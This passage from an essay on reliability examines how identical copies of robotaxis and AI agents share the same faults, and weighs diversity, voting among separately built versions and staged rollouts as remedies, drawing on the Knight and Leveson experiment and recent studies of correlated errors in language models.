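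It is also unclear how far the lesson extends beyond power cuts. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman says regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations in a catastrophe. The next citywide event was flooding, which a map of blacked-out districts doesn't help a car handle. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars caused traffic jams during a storm in November because they couldn't get through flooded streets.

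### One fault in every copy

Identical copies share their faults as well as what they learn. Suppose a fault causes one failure per million miles, and engineers need six weeks to repair it. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week will discover the fault quickly, within two days on average, but it will have about 24 more failures before the repair is ready.

The expected number of repeats is the failure rate times the weekly exposure times the weeks until repair. In a fleet ten times as large, the fault appears in about four hours instead of two days, but it recurs 240 times before the engineers repair it, unless they also work ten times as fast. The numbers can be much larger for AI agents. If each of 30,000 agents makes a certain mistake once per 10,000 hours, together they make it 72 times a day, or about 1,000 times during a two-week repair.

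A company can reduce repeats of a failure by keeping the copies out of the situation where it occurs until a fix is ready, but it has to withdraw all of them. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) covers one such withdrawal, California's freeway ban after the construction-zone incidents. If two human taxi drivers drove into a construction zone, the state would suspend two licenses, but with identical cars it makes sense to stop every one because any of them might have done the same.

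Using identical copies also changes when failures happen. Suppose 1,000 workers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they are people who fail for unrelated reasons, one failure a day is typical, and a day with five or more happens less than twice a year. If they are copies that all fail under the same trigger, and the trigger occurs on average once in 1,000 days, they typically go years without a failure and then all fail together. Both groups average one failure a day, but a city that can deal with one stalled car a day would have its streets blocked by 1,000 at once.

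### Diversity as a remedy

A company could run several different systems, so that a fault in one leaves the others working. It could also have them check each other's answers. Both plans depend on the systems failing in different situations.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran a million more.

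Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Several programmers had made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, one can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

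A majority vote among versions helps much less when the same inputs are difficult for all of them. Suppose each version fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were spread evenly over all inputs, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. Now suppose all the failures fall on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each version has a 10% chance of failing. Each version still fails on one input in 1,000, but two of them fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. A majority vote among three versions would then reduce the failures per million inputs from 1,000 to 280, compared with 3 if failures were spread evenly.

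Knight and Leveson concluded that separate versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that they are useless. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they complained that supporters of the method had made inaccurate statements about their work.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI instead of students. It combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently. Many of the versions had made the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

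Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence to date that the method is useful with coding agents. Much of the gain comes from outvoting one version that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single versions would be about 173. The groups that failed did so about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419, so nearly all of them must have failed on much the same inputs. Voting removed isolated errors but almost none of those caused by a shared misunderstanding. A fairer measure of the gain is that 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of the single versions.

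In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested LLM-generated code on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting gave only 24% of the possible gain. Asking a model for unconventional solutions made almost no difference, so a developer can't get much diversity by giving identical copies different instructions.

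They found that failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest input a program must accept, than on ordinary tests. Diversity therefore protects least on the unusual inputs that make up a long tail, where a company would most want a second opinion.

Language models also agree on wrong answers outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Even people who have never met can agree more often than 33%, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. More worryingly, more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this continues, it will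 become harder to find models that make different mistakes as models improve.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The study attributes the vote's lower score to these shared errors, but giving weaker models as many votes as the best one may also explain part of it. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so a method that could tell which model to trust would be very useful.

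All these studies can measure shared failures because the systems fail fairly often. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions of extremely reliable software fail independently, for the same reason that testing cannot show a single version to be that reliable.

Even complete independence would not reduce the average number of failures unless the systems check each other. Suppose the fleet that drives 4 million miles a week uses ten different systems in equal numbers, and each has its own fault that causes a failure once per million miles. Each fault causes an average of 2.4 failures in six weeks, so the ten together still cause 24. The company is protected against all its cars failing at once, and a regulator can suspend one system while nine-tenths of the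 cars keep driving.

In return, the company gives up some of the benefit of pooling. If each of the ten systems learned only from its own cars, each would have a tenth of the experience, and at a = 2 its unseen share would be about three times as high. The company could train all ten on the shared logs, but systems that learn from the same examples may also develop the same blind spots. Its engineers would also have to make and check every repair ten times.

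An easier form of diversity is to install each update on a few copies first. If 1% of the fleet gets the new version, those cars drive 40,000 miles a week in total. A fault that causes a failure every 10,000 miles would show up about four times in the first week, before the update reached the other 99% of the cars. A fault that causes one every million miles would take 25 weeks to appear on average, and few companies would hold back an update that long.
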